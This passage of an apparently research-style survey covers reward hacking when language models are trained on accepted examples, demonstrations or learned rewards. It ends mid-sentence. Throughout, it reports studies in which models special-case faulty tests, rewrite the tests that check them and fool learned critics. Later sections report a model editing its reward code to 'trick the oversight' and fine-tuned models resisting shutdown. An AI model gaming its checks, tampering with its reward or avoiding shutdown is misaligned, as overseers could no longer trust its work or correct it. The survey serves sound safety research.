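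The same thing could happen in the coding task. A student might first write a comment claiming that the client wants `is_prime(7)` to return False. The teacher would probably assign the special-casing line a low probability without the comment and a high probability after it. The comment might score badly once, but every later line that depends on it would score well. If each token's update uses only that token's own log-ratio, the comment gets no direct credit for the later agreement, though the full gradient of the objective does give it that credit. *Mismatch Matters* presents its explanation of how the loops emerge in training as a conjecture.

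Distillation can also remove good behaviour. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that when a student produces a correct answer that its teacher gives a low probability, matching the teacher makes the student unlearn it. The paper's method trains on a correct answer only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and on an incorrect answer only if the teacher gives it a lower one. The method therefore needs a correctness check as well as a teacher. If that check is the faulty test suite, and the teacher gives the special-cased program a higher probability than the student does, the method trains on that program. The tests mark the honest program incorrect, so the method discards it whenever the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

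A model can also be its own teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of the model, the teacher, is given the problem and a reference solution. Another copy, the student, is given only the problem and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists demonstrations among the information that developers give only to the teacher, so this is another way to learn from accepted examples. If the accepted program is special-cased, the teacher will presumably favour special-casing in the student's attempts too. The teacher's extra information could also recreate the problem of demonstrators who read the client's messages. *A Good Self-Teacher* reports that distillation from a better-informed teacher can make the student worse.

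### Rewarding similarity to a reference answer

Developers who have demonstrations but no teacher model can score an answer by how closely it resembles the demonstration for the same prompt. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, turn both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning, and use the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

$$r(x, y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

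Here $y^*$ is the demonstration and $E$ is the embedding model. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt. A common way to update the policy is to compare each answer's similarity to the demonstration with the group's average. If the average is 0.80, an answer at 0.88 becomes more probable and one at 0.75 becomes less probable.

This reward is a fixed, imperfect score, and the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses. A special-cased program that is otherwise identical to the honest reference might score 0.98, while an honest program with a different layout might score only 0.93. Special-casing earns nothing extra here, but the reward barely discourages it. One of the two embedding models in the experiments also processes only the first 512 tokens, while the policy may write up to 4,096, so nothing after the cut-off affects the similarity. Wang and colleagues consider 512 tokens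 sufficient for most outputs.

The RLSR paper compares RLSR with SFT on 18 benchmarks, using three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets of 100,000 examples each. With the smaller embedding model, RLSR beat SFT on 9 to 16 of the benchmarks, depending on the model and dataset. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.3% of comparisons after RLSR, 21.0% after SFT and 30.7% after both in turn.

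Some of RLSR's advantage comes from SFT lowering some of the model's scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same Qwen model scored 81.5% before training, 73.5% after SFT on one of the datasets and 83.2% after RLSR. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, SFT raised the score from 56.7% to 65.2%, while RLSR did not change it. RLSR may therefore have changed the model less, which would also limit any exploits.

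Wang and colleagues added one safeguard, a 1-point penalty for an answer that repeats a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference. They describe it as a precaution, since training was stable without it. Their evaluation covers ability, bias and factual accuracy, but does not test for answers that score high on similarity without being good.

### Training a classifier on the demonstrations

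Similarity to one reference penalises good answers that happen to differ from it. Adversarial imitation asks instead whether an answer could have come from the demonstrators at all. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, derive its objective for language models by reversing the KL divergence that SFT minimises. SFT penalises a policy for rarely producing what the demonstrators produce. The reversed divergence penalises it for producing what they rarely would, and calculating this requires the demonstrators' probability for each output, which nobody knows. A classifier $D$ can estimate what is missing. If it learns perfectly to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs, then

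$$D(y \mid x) = \frac{p_D(y \mid x)}{p_D(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

and the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log D(y \mid x) - \log\big(1 - D(y \mid x)\big)$$

equals $\log p_D(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the log-ratio from on-policy distillation, with the demonstrators in place of the teacher. An output that the classifier considers 90% likely to be a demonstration earns 2.2, and one at 10% earns $-2.2$.

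In one step of training, the policy writes outputs, the classifier learns to separate them from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning makes the outputs with high rewards more probable. The policy can exploit the classifier's errors, as it can those of any learned reward. For example, it can add the honest demonstrators' note about conflicting tests to a special-cased program. Retraining the classifier offers some protection, because once most of the policy's outputs include the note, the note no longer separates the two sources and the classifier must learn another difference.

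Sun and van der Schaar avoid this repeated training because it is unstable and computationally demanding. They train the classifier once and then use it as a reward model, which makes the choice of training data critical. The demonstrations come from people or a stronger model, whose writing differs from the initial model's in many ways unrelated to quality, such as a preference for certain verbs or a particular format. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the initial model's outputs may learn to detect the source of an answer instead of its quality, which can lead to reward hacking. They expect the problem to be worse if the negative examples come from the model after SFT, because its answers are closer to the demonstrations in quality and the remaining differences are mainly stylistic.

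They solve this by leaving the demonstrations out of this stage. The positive examples are the model's outputs after SFT, and the negative examples are its outputs before SFT. The two sets share most of their features, so they differ mainly in what the model learned from SFT.

They tested this on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 writing the demonstrations. The policies were GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma for helpfulness. Each policy wrote several answers after SFT, a reward model picked the best, and GPT-4 compared the result with other methods:

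| Best-of-$n$ with the reward learned from demonstrations, compared with | Task | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | Harmless | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| SFT alone | Helpful | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-$n$ with a reward learned from human preferences | Harmless | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Best-of-$n$ with a reward learned from human preferences | Helpful | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

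Of the three reward models built from demonstrations, theirs also earned the highest scores from independent reward models. This is an indirect check for overoptimisation, since a classifier that detected only style would be little help in picking better answers. However, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also judged the comparisons, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. The comparison did not include a count of exploits.

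The method also has a weakness if the demonstrations contain exploits. Suppose the initial model special-cases `is_prime` 1% of the time, the demonstrators do so 5% of the time, and SFT matches them exactly. SFT has made special-casing five times as common, so an ideal classifier gives it a reward of $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The honest program has become slightly less common and gets about $-0.04$. If the model writes 16 programs and the classifier picks the one with the highest reward, it picks a special-cased program whenever there is one, which is 56% of the time, compared with 5% in the demonstrations. If developers kept retraining the classifier against the demonstrations, it would push the rate back down once it rose above 5%.

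### Inferring a reward and updating it

Inverse reinforcement learning can do this retraining explicitly. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, look for a reward $r_\phi$ whose best policy would make the demonstrations as probable as possible:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi^*_{r_\phi}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is again the set of demonstrations, and $\pi^*_{r_\phi}$ is the policy that maximises $r_\phi$ minus a KL penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward model. The reward update uses the standard reward-model loss, always with a demonstration as the chosen answer and the policy's own output as the rejected one.

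This loss is largest when the policy's output scores well above the demonstration, as an exploit might, and the next update then sharply lowers that output's score. Because the method takes the demonstrators' answers as the standard, it can correct exploits, but it also lowers the scores of answers better than the demonstrators' and so discourages the policy from surpassing them.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. They used 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time with the learned reward. The reward model also became better at predicting human preferences that weren't in its training data, so it wasn't only detecting which model wrote a summary. However, the large model had gone through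 RLHF, so its summaries already reflected human comparisons and any flaws in the reward model used to train it.

In a second experiment, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of dialogues. On a benchmark that asks reward models to score the better of two answers higher, the results were:

| Category | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
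| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Average, including a category of harder chats | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The learned reward's accuracy on safety ended up no better than chance, even as its average accuracy improved. This may be because the dialogues contain few refusals, so the reward model did not learn to score refusals highly, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation. Optimising such a reward would not train a policy to favour safe answers. In their main experiments, they report win rates, benchmark scores and the reward's accuracy, but not how often the policy exploited the reward.

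### A policy that learned to fool its critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a similar contest to train models to reason when the demonstrations show only final answers. In its method, RARO, one language model serves as both policy and critic, and reinforcement learning trains both roles. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic then compares that answer with an expert's and either picks one as the expert's or chooses a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking correctly, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, and each gets a smaller reward for a tie.

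7-billion-parameter models trained with RARO solved 57.5% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 42.3% for SFT on the same demonstrations and 66.2% for reinforcement learning with a checker for correct answers. In poetry writing, where no checker exists, GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poems to the expert's in 25% of comparisons, and the SFT model's in 5.9%.

Cai and colleagues observed that during training the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies to "hack" the critic, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them. To prevent this, they drew half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, exploiting the critic in effect cancelled the method's benefit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 35.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% with the store and 35.7% after SFT.

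A checker that wasn't used in training scored the mathematics answers, so the policy's gains there can't come only from fooling the critic. The poetry results lack a comparable check. The rewards for both roles swung up and down during the poetry training, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages. They didn't measure how often a finished policy relies on an exploit.

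### Counting exploits when demonstrations restrain a faulty test

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did measure it. Their method, VARL, gives a policy the product of two scores:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D\big(\phi(y), x\big)$$

Here $D$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that $y$ is a demonstration, and $\phi$ extracts the classifier's input features. In each step, the policy generates answers, the classifier trains on demonstrations and on the answers that passed, and reinforcement learning updates the policy with the product.

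The choice of $\phi$ matters because classifiers pick up surface features. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and showed the classifier the full text, the classifier relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then varied widely during training, and the stories won fewer comparisons. Showing the classifier short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier. But the classifier can't penalize exploits that involve only what $\phi$ leaves out.

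The experiment measures exploits on a number puzzle in which the model combines three or four integers to reach a target. The model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, and is told not to change the test. Training runs the returned solution against the returned test, so a model can pass by rewriting the test. The hacking rate is the share of answers that pass the returned test minus the share that pass the original one. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which hacked the test.

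Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT on these demonstrations, then applied one of several kinds of further training. Reinforcement learning on the test result alone led to a hacking rate above 96% at every strength of KL penalty they tried. They suggest that hacked answers reuse so many of the SFT model's tokens that the penalty on them is small. The model trained with VARL hacked 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained on the original test. SFT alone and training on the classifier alone also led to little hacking, but neither improved accuracy much.

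At equal usefulness, these results favour demonstrations, but only when combined with a test. They come from one small model and one exploit that is easy to detect, because a classifier that sees both files can notice a rewritten test. Multiplying the scores was also important. Suppose a hacked answer and an honest one both pass the test, with $D = 0.05$ for the hack and $D = 0.6$ for the honest answer. Adding the scores gives the hack 1.05 and the honest answer 1.6, while multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0.6.

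Hacking rose briefly around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues think that once hacks became common, the classifier learned to recognise them as the model's work. But a perfect classifier would not explain a final rate of 1%. If hacks made up 1% of the policy's passing answers and 10% of the demonstrations, a perfect classifier would give a hack a score of $0.10/(0.10+0.01) \approx 0.91$ and an honest answer $0.90/(0.90+0.99) \approx 0.48$. The policy would then get more reward for hacking until it hacked as often as the demonstrators did. The classifier may have pushed hacking below the demonstrations' rate because the policy's hacks looked different from o4-mini's. A policy that copied the demonstrators' hacks more closely could have kept them.

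## Experiments in which exploits enter the accepted examples

Damani and colleagues knew that 10% of their demonstrations rewrote the test. Developers who select examples with a learned score rarely know what share of them are exploits, because an exploit enters the data when it scores as well as good work. They may notice the exploit only later, in the trained model's writing.

### Selection by a flawed reward model

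*SuperHF*, a 2023 class project at Stanford University by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, replaced reinforcement learning with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The project generated a batch of answers to each prompt and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring one. The average score rose steadily over 2,000 batches.

The answers also began to end the same way. When asked how tourists pay in countries with other currencies, the final model gave one unhelpful sentence, followed by a long string of thanks, smileys and goodbyes. Chatain and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to hack the reward model. On a prompt about making a friend's fridge stink, a refusal that one of them wrote scored 0.36 out of 1, while the final model's refusal, with its goodbyes, scored 0.53. An earlier version of the model had scored 0.56 on the same prompt without any goodbyes, so the ending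 didn't raise the score there. The model had apparently learned the ending because it raised scores on other prompts, and then used it everywhere.

During training, the model's benchmark scores fell from 0.627 to 0.559 for helpfulness, from 0.770 to 0.705 for honesty and from 0.638 to 0.534 for harmlessness. This looks like overoptimisation, and Chatain and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a fairly small reward model. A model trained by reinforcement learning did better on all three benchmarks, but its reward never rose, so the two models were not equally optimised. Chatain and colleagues did not report what share of the accepted answers contained an exploit.

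In a larger version of the project, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, used LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model. It wrote 16 answers at a time, and SFT again trained it on the best one. They also added a penalty to the loss:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first term equals the SFT loss on the accepted answers, up to a constant. The second keeps the policy's answers varied by penalising it for no longer writing what the original model $\pi_0$ would have written.

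Without the second term, the model reached the highest rewards, but its answers to different prompts became very similar. Common patterns among the models that collapsed this way were apologetic refusals, irrelevant platitudes and claims to work in technical support at a large company. With $\beta = 0.35$, the reward was slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the original model's. Similarity is only a partial measure of reward hacking. It detects a stock ending, but it can miss programs that special-case different tests, because they may have little text in common.

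Mukobi and colleagues measured reward with a second reward model, trained on a separate half of the human comparisons. The two reward models scored answers similarly, so this test would not have revealed a flaw common to both halves of the data. GPT-4's preferences gave a more independent check. When training started from the original LLaMA, GPT-4 rated the resulting model well below simpler baselines, which Mukobi and colleagues suspected was due to overoptimisation. When training started from an instruction-tuned version, GPT-4 ranked the result first of eight models, while reinforcement learning from the same starting model lowered its rating.

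That last result only slightly favours selection. Reinforcement learning was hard to tune in these experiments, and reward rose in only 15% of its runs, compared with 85% for SuperHF. GPT-4's preferences were also circular, since the top-ranked model lost direct comparisons to a simpler, lower-ranked one.

### Hardening the reward model

If flaws in the reward model harm selection, fixing them should improve what it selects. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of online posts, using 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers repeatedly used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, then trained it to lower the scores of its picks relative to ordinary summaries. A second loss term required the reward model to keep predicting the human comparisons, so it could not just score everything low.

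A larger language model then compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the selected summaries won:

| Reward model | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Hardened | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The model that wrote the summaries, trained only by SFT, had a win rate of 25.6%. Selecting among its summaries with even the ordinary reward model therefore gave better results, and they kept improving with more summaries to choose from. Like Gao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues didn't train a model on the selected answers.

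The hardened reward model's advantage shows that the ordinary one often failed to select better summaries, but not how many of the ordinary model's selections were exploits, because random error can also lead a reward model to select a worse summary.

The reward model's flaws did much more damage under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A policy trained this way on the ordinary reward model won only 7.2% of comparisons. Choosing among 128 summaries never did nearly as badly, presumably because selection can't move far from the model that writes them. But with a KL penalty, a policy trained on the same reward model won 40.2%, more than any of the selected sets.

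### When the rule accepts only exploits

Other researchers have deliberately used an acceptance rule that rewards misbehaviour. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini by expert iteration, which here means one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on each of a series of tasks taken from earlier work by Denison and colleagues. An attempt could get a high reward only by gaming the task, so every accepted example was an exploit.

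They compared two ways of producing attempts. In the standard method, the model tried each task once. In the other, it could see the reward for its attempt, reflect on how to improve and try again, up to five times. Only the attempt that succeeded entered the training set. Both methods had the same budget of output tokens, and each ran three times:

| Task | What the rule accepted | Accepted examples, single attempts | Accepted examples, with reflection |
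|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a philosophical question | Agreeing with the user's stated view | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Rate a poor set of poems | A score of at least 3 out of 5 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Verify a checklist that warns of a later check | Claiming that unfinished work is complete | none, none, 19 | 12, 45, 5 |
| Verify the same checklist without the warning | The same false claim | none, none, 342 | 78, 144, none |

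A run stopped when it produced fewer than ten accepted examples, so "none" marks a task on which that run did no training.

The third standard run shows how quickly copying can spread an exploit. Before any training, gpt-4o-mini never made the false claim in 10,240 single attempts at the unwarned checklist. After SFT on the earlier tasks, ending with 19 examples from the other checklist, it made the claim 342 times within a budget of 100,000 output tokens. That is under 300 tokens per accepted example, so a large share of its attempts must have succeeded. But the two checklists are nearly identical, so the model needed to generalize only a little to repeat the exploit.

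McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested transfer to a more serious exploit that no training example contained. They asked the model how many training episodes had taken place, a question that none of its files answered, and gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model edited that code to increase its reward, though very rarely. Models trained with the standard method never did this. In one case, the model's private reasoning included a plan to "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score".

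This is weak evidence that reflection itself made the model more likely to tamper with its reward. Only one standard run reached the end of the training tasks, compared with two runs with reflection, so the models differed in the exploits they had trained on as well as in the kind of attempts they learned from. *Honesty to Subterfuge* states in its conference abstract that reflection "increases" the tendency to learn such exploits, but the wording in the full paper is "may increase", which fits three small runs better.

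The more reliable finding is that the way a model generates attempts affects whether exploits reach the acceptance rule. Selection cannot accept an exploit that the model never writes, and the original gpt-4o-mini never falsified the unwarned checklist in single attempts. When it could reflect between attempts, it did so in 2% of sequences, with no change to its parameters. A flaw in the rule may therefore do no harm for a long time, until developers change how they generate attempts. The earlier limit, that selection can make an output at most $1/a$ times as probable, is relative to the output's probability under the conditions in which the model wrote the attempts. If the model wrote them after reflecting, the limit doesn't restrict how far its single-attempt behaviour can change.

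### Demonstrating harmless exploits

Exploits can also spread without any acceptance rule during training. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues built a fixed set of more than a thousand demonstrations of exploits on short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. A typical request described the grading method, and the demonstrated answer satisfied it without doing the task well. They used SFT to train two versions of GPT-4.1 and two of Qwen3 on these examples.

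A model that learns to exploit such tasks has only learned what its examples contain, so the important tests used other tasks. The fine-tuned models exploited new tasks too. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them high rewards. Although this training used no score, the models behaved as if they were trying to get a high one.

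GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways that were unrelated to grading and absent from the demonstrations. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want tests on more realistic tasks.

These results contradict the strong form of the claim that training on accepted examples avoids reward hacking, even when the set of examples is fixed. They also show why reviewers can't judge a demonstration only by the damage it would do if repeated. A bad poem that meets a grading rule harms nobody, and a reviewer might reasonably accept it, but a thousand such examples can teach a model to satisfy the grader instead of helping the user.

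### Filtering out answers that use a leaked hint

A better acceptance rule should reduce exploits if it can detect them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so the model could give the right answer without solving the problem, while its written reasoning could still look plausible.

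To find out which answers used the hint, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted an answer as honest only if the model was correct with both hints. By this test, true accuracy was 48.4% after reinforcement learning on problems without hints. After reinforcement learning on problems with hints, it was 5.7%, although the model answered correctly 67.9% of the time with the correct hint.

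Wang and colleagues then went back to an earlier checkpoint, before the exploit had taken over. This model answered the training problems again, an automatic check kept the correct answers, and SFT trained the model on a subset of them. The experiment compared three ways of choosing that subset:

- **Random selection** made no attempt to remove exploits.
- **TRACE**, an existing method, cuts the model's reasoning short at several points and makes it answer. If it can answer correctly very early, it has probably used a shortcut.
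- **Gradient fingerprints**, their own method, start from the direction in which training on an answer would move the model's parameters. They calculate this for a small set of added parameters, compress it to 1,024 numbers and sort the answers into two groups. A strong language model then reads 16 answers from each group to decide which group is more honest.

They repeated the experiment on programming problems with a similar hint. Subtracting true accuracy from accuracy with the correct hint gives the share of problems that the model answered correctly only because of the hint:

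| Training | Maths, true accuracy | Maths, exploits | Code, true accuracy | Code, exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| SFT, random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% |
| SFT, TRACE | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| SFT, gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% |
| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 65.7% |

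SFT on a random subset of correct answers increased exploits on both tasks, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. The increase was larger on code, where the model already relied more on the hint. At the earlier checkpoint, exploits made up about 60% of its correct answers on the code test problems and 27% on the maths ones, though the shares among the training examples may have differed.

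The results better support the comparative claim that training on accepted demonstrations leads to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning. On code, SFT with random selection and continued reinforcement learning ended with almost the same true accuracy, but the exploit rate was 39% after SFT and 66% after reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SFT went through only one round of selection while reinforcement learning continued until the exploit dominated. Further rounds of random selection might have narrowed the difference.

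Filtering by fingerprints produced the best results on both tasks, but recovered only part of the lost ability. On maths, true accuracy rose 6.6 points from the earlier checkpoint, which closed 37% of the gap to the model trained without hints. The filtered SFT started from a checkpoint saved before true accuracy collapsed to 5.7%, so it did not have to repair the collapsed model. The test sets were also small. With 440 maths problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.3 points, so the 2.1-point lead over TRACE could be due to chance.

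When Wang and colleagues checked the filtered maths examples by changing the hint, 88% were honest, compared with 71% of those that TRACE selected. SFT on the filtered set reduced the model's exploit rate even though 12% of the examples were exploits, because the unfiltered model exploited the hint more often than that.

A reviewer who only read the answers could have badly underestimated how many exploits remained. On code, the language model that read the sample answers rated 94% to 100% of those from the cleaner group as honest, while the test that changed the hints put that group's honest share at only 55% to 59%. Reading was still enough to tell the better group from the worse one.

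The method also worked less well once exploits made up more than 90% of the correct maths answers. The sorting step tends to form groups of similar size, which is a poor fit when honest answers are so rare. Any filter can also keep only the honest successes that the model still produces.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem without planting a hint. On multiple-choice logic questions, a model can guess correctly after faulty reasoning, and a rule that checks only the final answer accepts the guess. Test accuracy was 45.6% at the earlier checkpoint, 44.3% after further reinforcement learning, 48.3% after SFT on randomly chosen correct answers, and 53.5% after SFT on answers selected by fingerprint. Even the randomly chosen answers improved accuracy, so accepting some faulty reasoning doesn't always make the model worse.

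### Repairing a model that already exploits its reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) filtered the outputs of a model that had learned to exploit its reward. They first reconstructed that reward by training a network to tell the model's answers from those of its predecessor. They then split the reconstructed reward into many small features and marked those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking. These included padding, repetition and stock refusals.

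In one of their four repair methods, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a rule picked the answer with a high score from the good features and a low score from the marked ones. The rule discarded the pick if the marked features still contributed too much, and SFT trained the model on the rest. Another repair method used reinforcement learning with a penalty on the same marked features:

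| Measure | Before repair | Filtered SFT | Reinforcement learning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 4.12 | 4.38 |
| Gap between proxy and true reward | 1.86 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 11.5% | 8.2% |

Filtered imitation worked, but reinforcement learning improved true reward more and left less reward hacking. For this repair, at least, the quality of the score seems to have mattered more than whether the model copied examples or maximised a reward. Beigi and colleagues report that filtered SFT used about half as much computation, which may justify choosing it despite the weaker result.

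Both methods depend on already knowing what the exploits look like. Beigi and colleagues estimate that marking the features takes 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, and they acknowledge that this limits the approach for unanticipated exploits. Wang and colleagues knew what to change when they measured their results because they had planted the hint themselves.

### What share of exploits is too many

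An experiment in which every example is an exploit can show that exploits spread through copying, but not how many a developer could safely tolerate. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, noting that exploits would probably be a small fraction of a realistic training set. They add that Denison and colleagues got qualitatively similar results in a more realistic version of the tasks, where training also rewarded ordinary helpful behaviour. Those results strengthen the finding but don't establish what fraction of exploits would be safe.

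A low share of exploits in the whole dataset can also be misleading. Suppose a developer accepts 10,000 programs, one for each task, and 100 of the tasks have faulty tests. If half of the programs for those 100 tasks are special-cased, the dataset contains 50 exploits, or 0.5%. A model that imitates the dataset perfectly will still special-case its programs for half of the tasks with faulty tests.

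In many artificial experiments, these two rates are the same because cheating is possible on every task. In Damani and colleagues' puzzles, exploits made up 10% of the demonstrations, and the demonstrator cheated on 10% of the tasks where it could. In ordinary data, cheating may be impossible on most tasks. To estimate the rate a model would learn, a developer would first have to find the tasks where an exploit was possible, including those where the demonstrator behaved honestly.

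## Experiments in which the exploits are removed from the examples

Removing every exploit from the accepted demonstrations leaves only honest work to imitate. This usually helps, but in some experiments the trained model still misbehaved more often than it had before training.

A model trained on examples with the exploits removed can still cheat, for several reasons. The reasoning written out before an honest answer may teach the model to think about cheating. The examples may carry statistical traces, invisible to any reviewer, of the model that wrote them. Or they may leave out the situations in which the model later misbehaves.

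### Honest programs written under an instruction to cheat

The most direct test comes from Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used short programming problems much like the `is_prime` task. Each prompt showed the model some test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the procedure was as follows:

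1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the task, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones. Otherwise, the prompt added, it wouldn't be rewarded.
2. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem. Under this prompt it special-cased a test 28% of the time, according to a language model acting as judge.
3. For each problem, the researchers picked one solution at random from those the judge considered honest, and dropped the problem if there were none. They ended up with 146 examples.
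4. SFT trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt, so each honest solution now followed an ordinary request.

Azarbal and colleagues then tested the model on new problems from the same source. It special-cased tests significantly more often than before training. They also trained a copy of the model on the honest solutions, but left the instruction to cheat in the system prompt. That copy special-cased tests less often than before training.

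Developers often use context distillation, in which they generate answers with a helpful instruction and then train the model on those answers without it, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were always there. Here, the same process led the model to behave partly as if it were still instructed to cheat, even though the filter had discarded every cheating solution.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often special-cased before training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more special-casing than training with it.

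The GPT-4o result weakens the case for imitation more than the other result does. The model was trained on a fixed set of examples that came from outside the model and contained no exploits, and nobody scored its outputs during training. Its rate of exploits still rose, which contradicts the claim that training on accepted examples never raises that rate. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it does not test the claim that imitation produces fewer exploits than reinforcement learning.

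### Whether the examples were really clean

A reader of the study suggested that the judge had missed some exploits. Even one or two in a set of 146 programs, about 1%, could be enough to matter. In another coding environment, models learned to hack from SFT data with as little as 1% exploits, and the hacking returned during later reinforcement learning.

Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to check by hand. She had read many of the examples and searched the whole set for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and had found and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had passed. She had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one, so nobody needed a judge to tell them apart. The researchers have published the data and the judge's code.

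Another reader worried that the filter might discard the problems on which the model is most inclined to cheat, leaving those where it talks about cheating but doesn't do it. Training on the remaining problems might teach the model to talk about cheating without teaching it to refrain when it is inclined to cheat. Azarbal answered that taking ten attempts per problem already reduced this bias. If a model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, that problem would stay in the set only 10% of the time with a single attempt, but 65% of the time with ten, so some bias remains.

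The study also reports that training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on only special-cased solutions. A reader called this comparison misleading, and the criticism seems fair. The ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat in every prompt, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. The study's results support this, since training on special-cased solutions without the instruction had the strongest effect. The objection doesn't affect the main finding, which compares the model before and after training.

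Azarbal and colleagues tested only this kind of coding problem, and they say the mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models hack today. Developers don't normally ask a model to cheat and then remove the request before training. But they do change prompts between generating data and training on it, and a prompt that stresses passing the tests could plausibly have a similar but weaker effect.

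### Reasoning about exploits without committing them

Each example contained the model's written reasoning as well as its program, and the filter judged only the program. The researchers had a language model go through the reasoning in the 146 examples:

| What the reasoning did | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Mentioned the test cases | 50% |
| Stated an intention to pass the tests | 32% |
| Noticed that a test was wrong | 20% |

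In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning identified this mistake and included a possible condition to work around it, but ended with the correct logic. Most examples looked more innocent. When a reader asked for a random sample, Azarbal classed two out of ten as suspicious, one as borderline and seven as innocent.

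(One of the seven has an ordinary bug. It should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it looks for zeros on the wrong side of each one, and so reports one swap for the list 0, 1, which is already in order. The filter guaranteed that the examples were free of special-casing, not that they were correct.)

SFT trains the model to copy the reasoning as well as the program. To see how this can increase exploits, suppose that a model special-cases a test only after reasoning about how to pass the tests. Then

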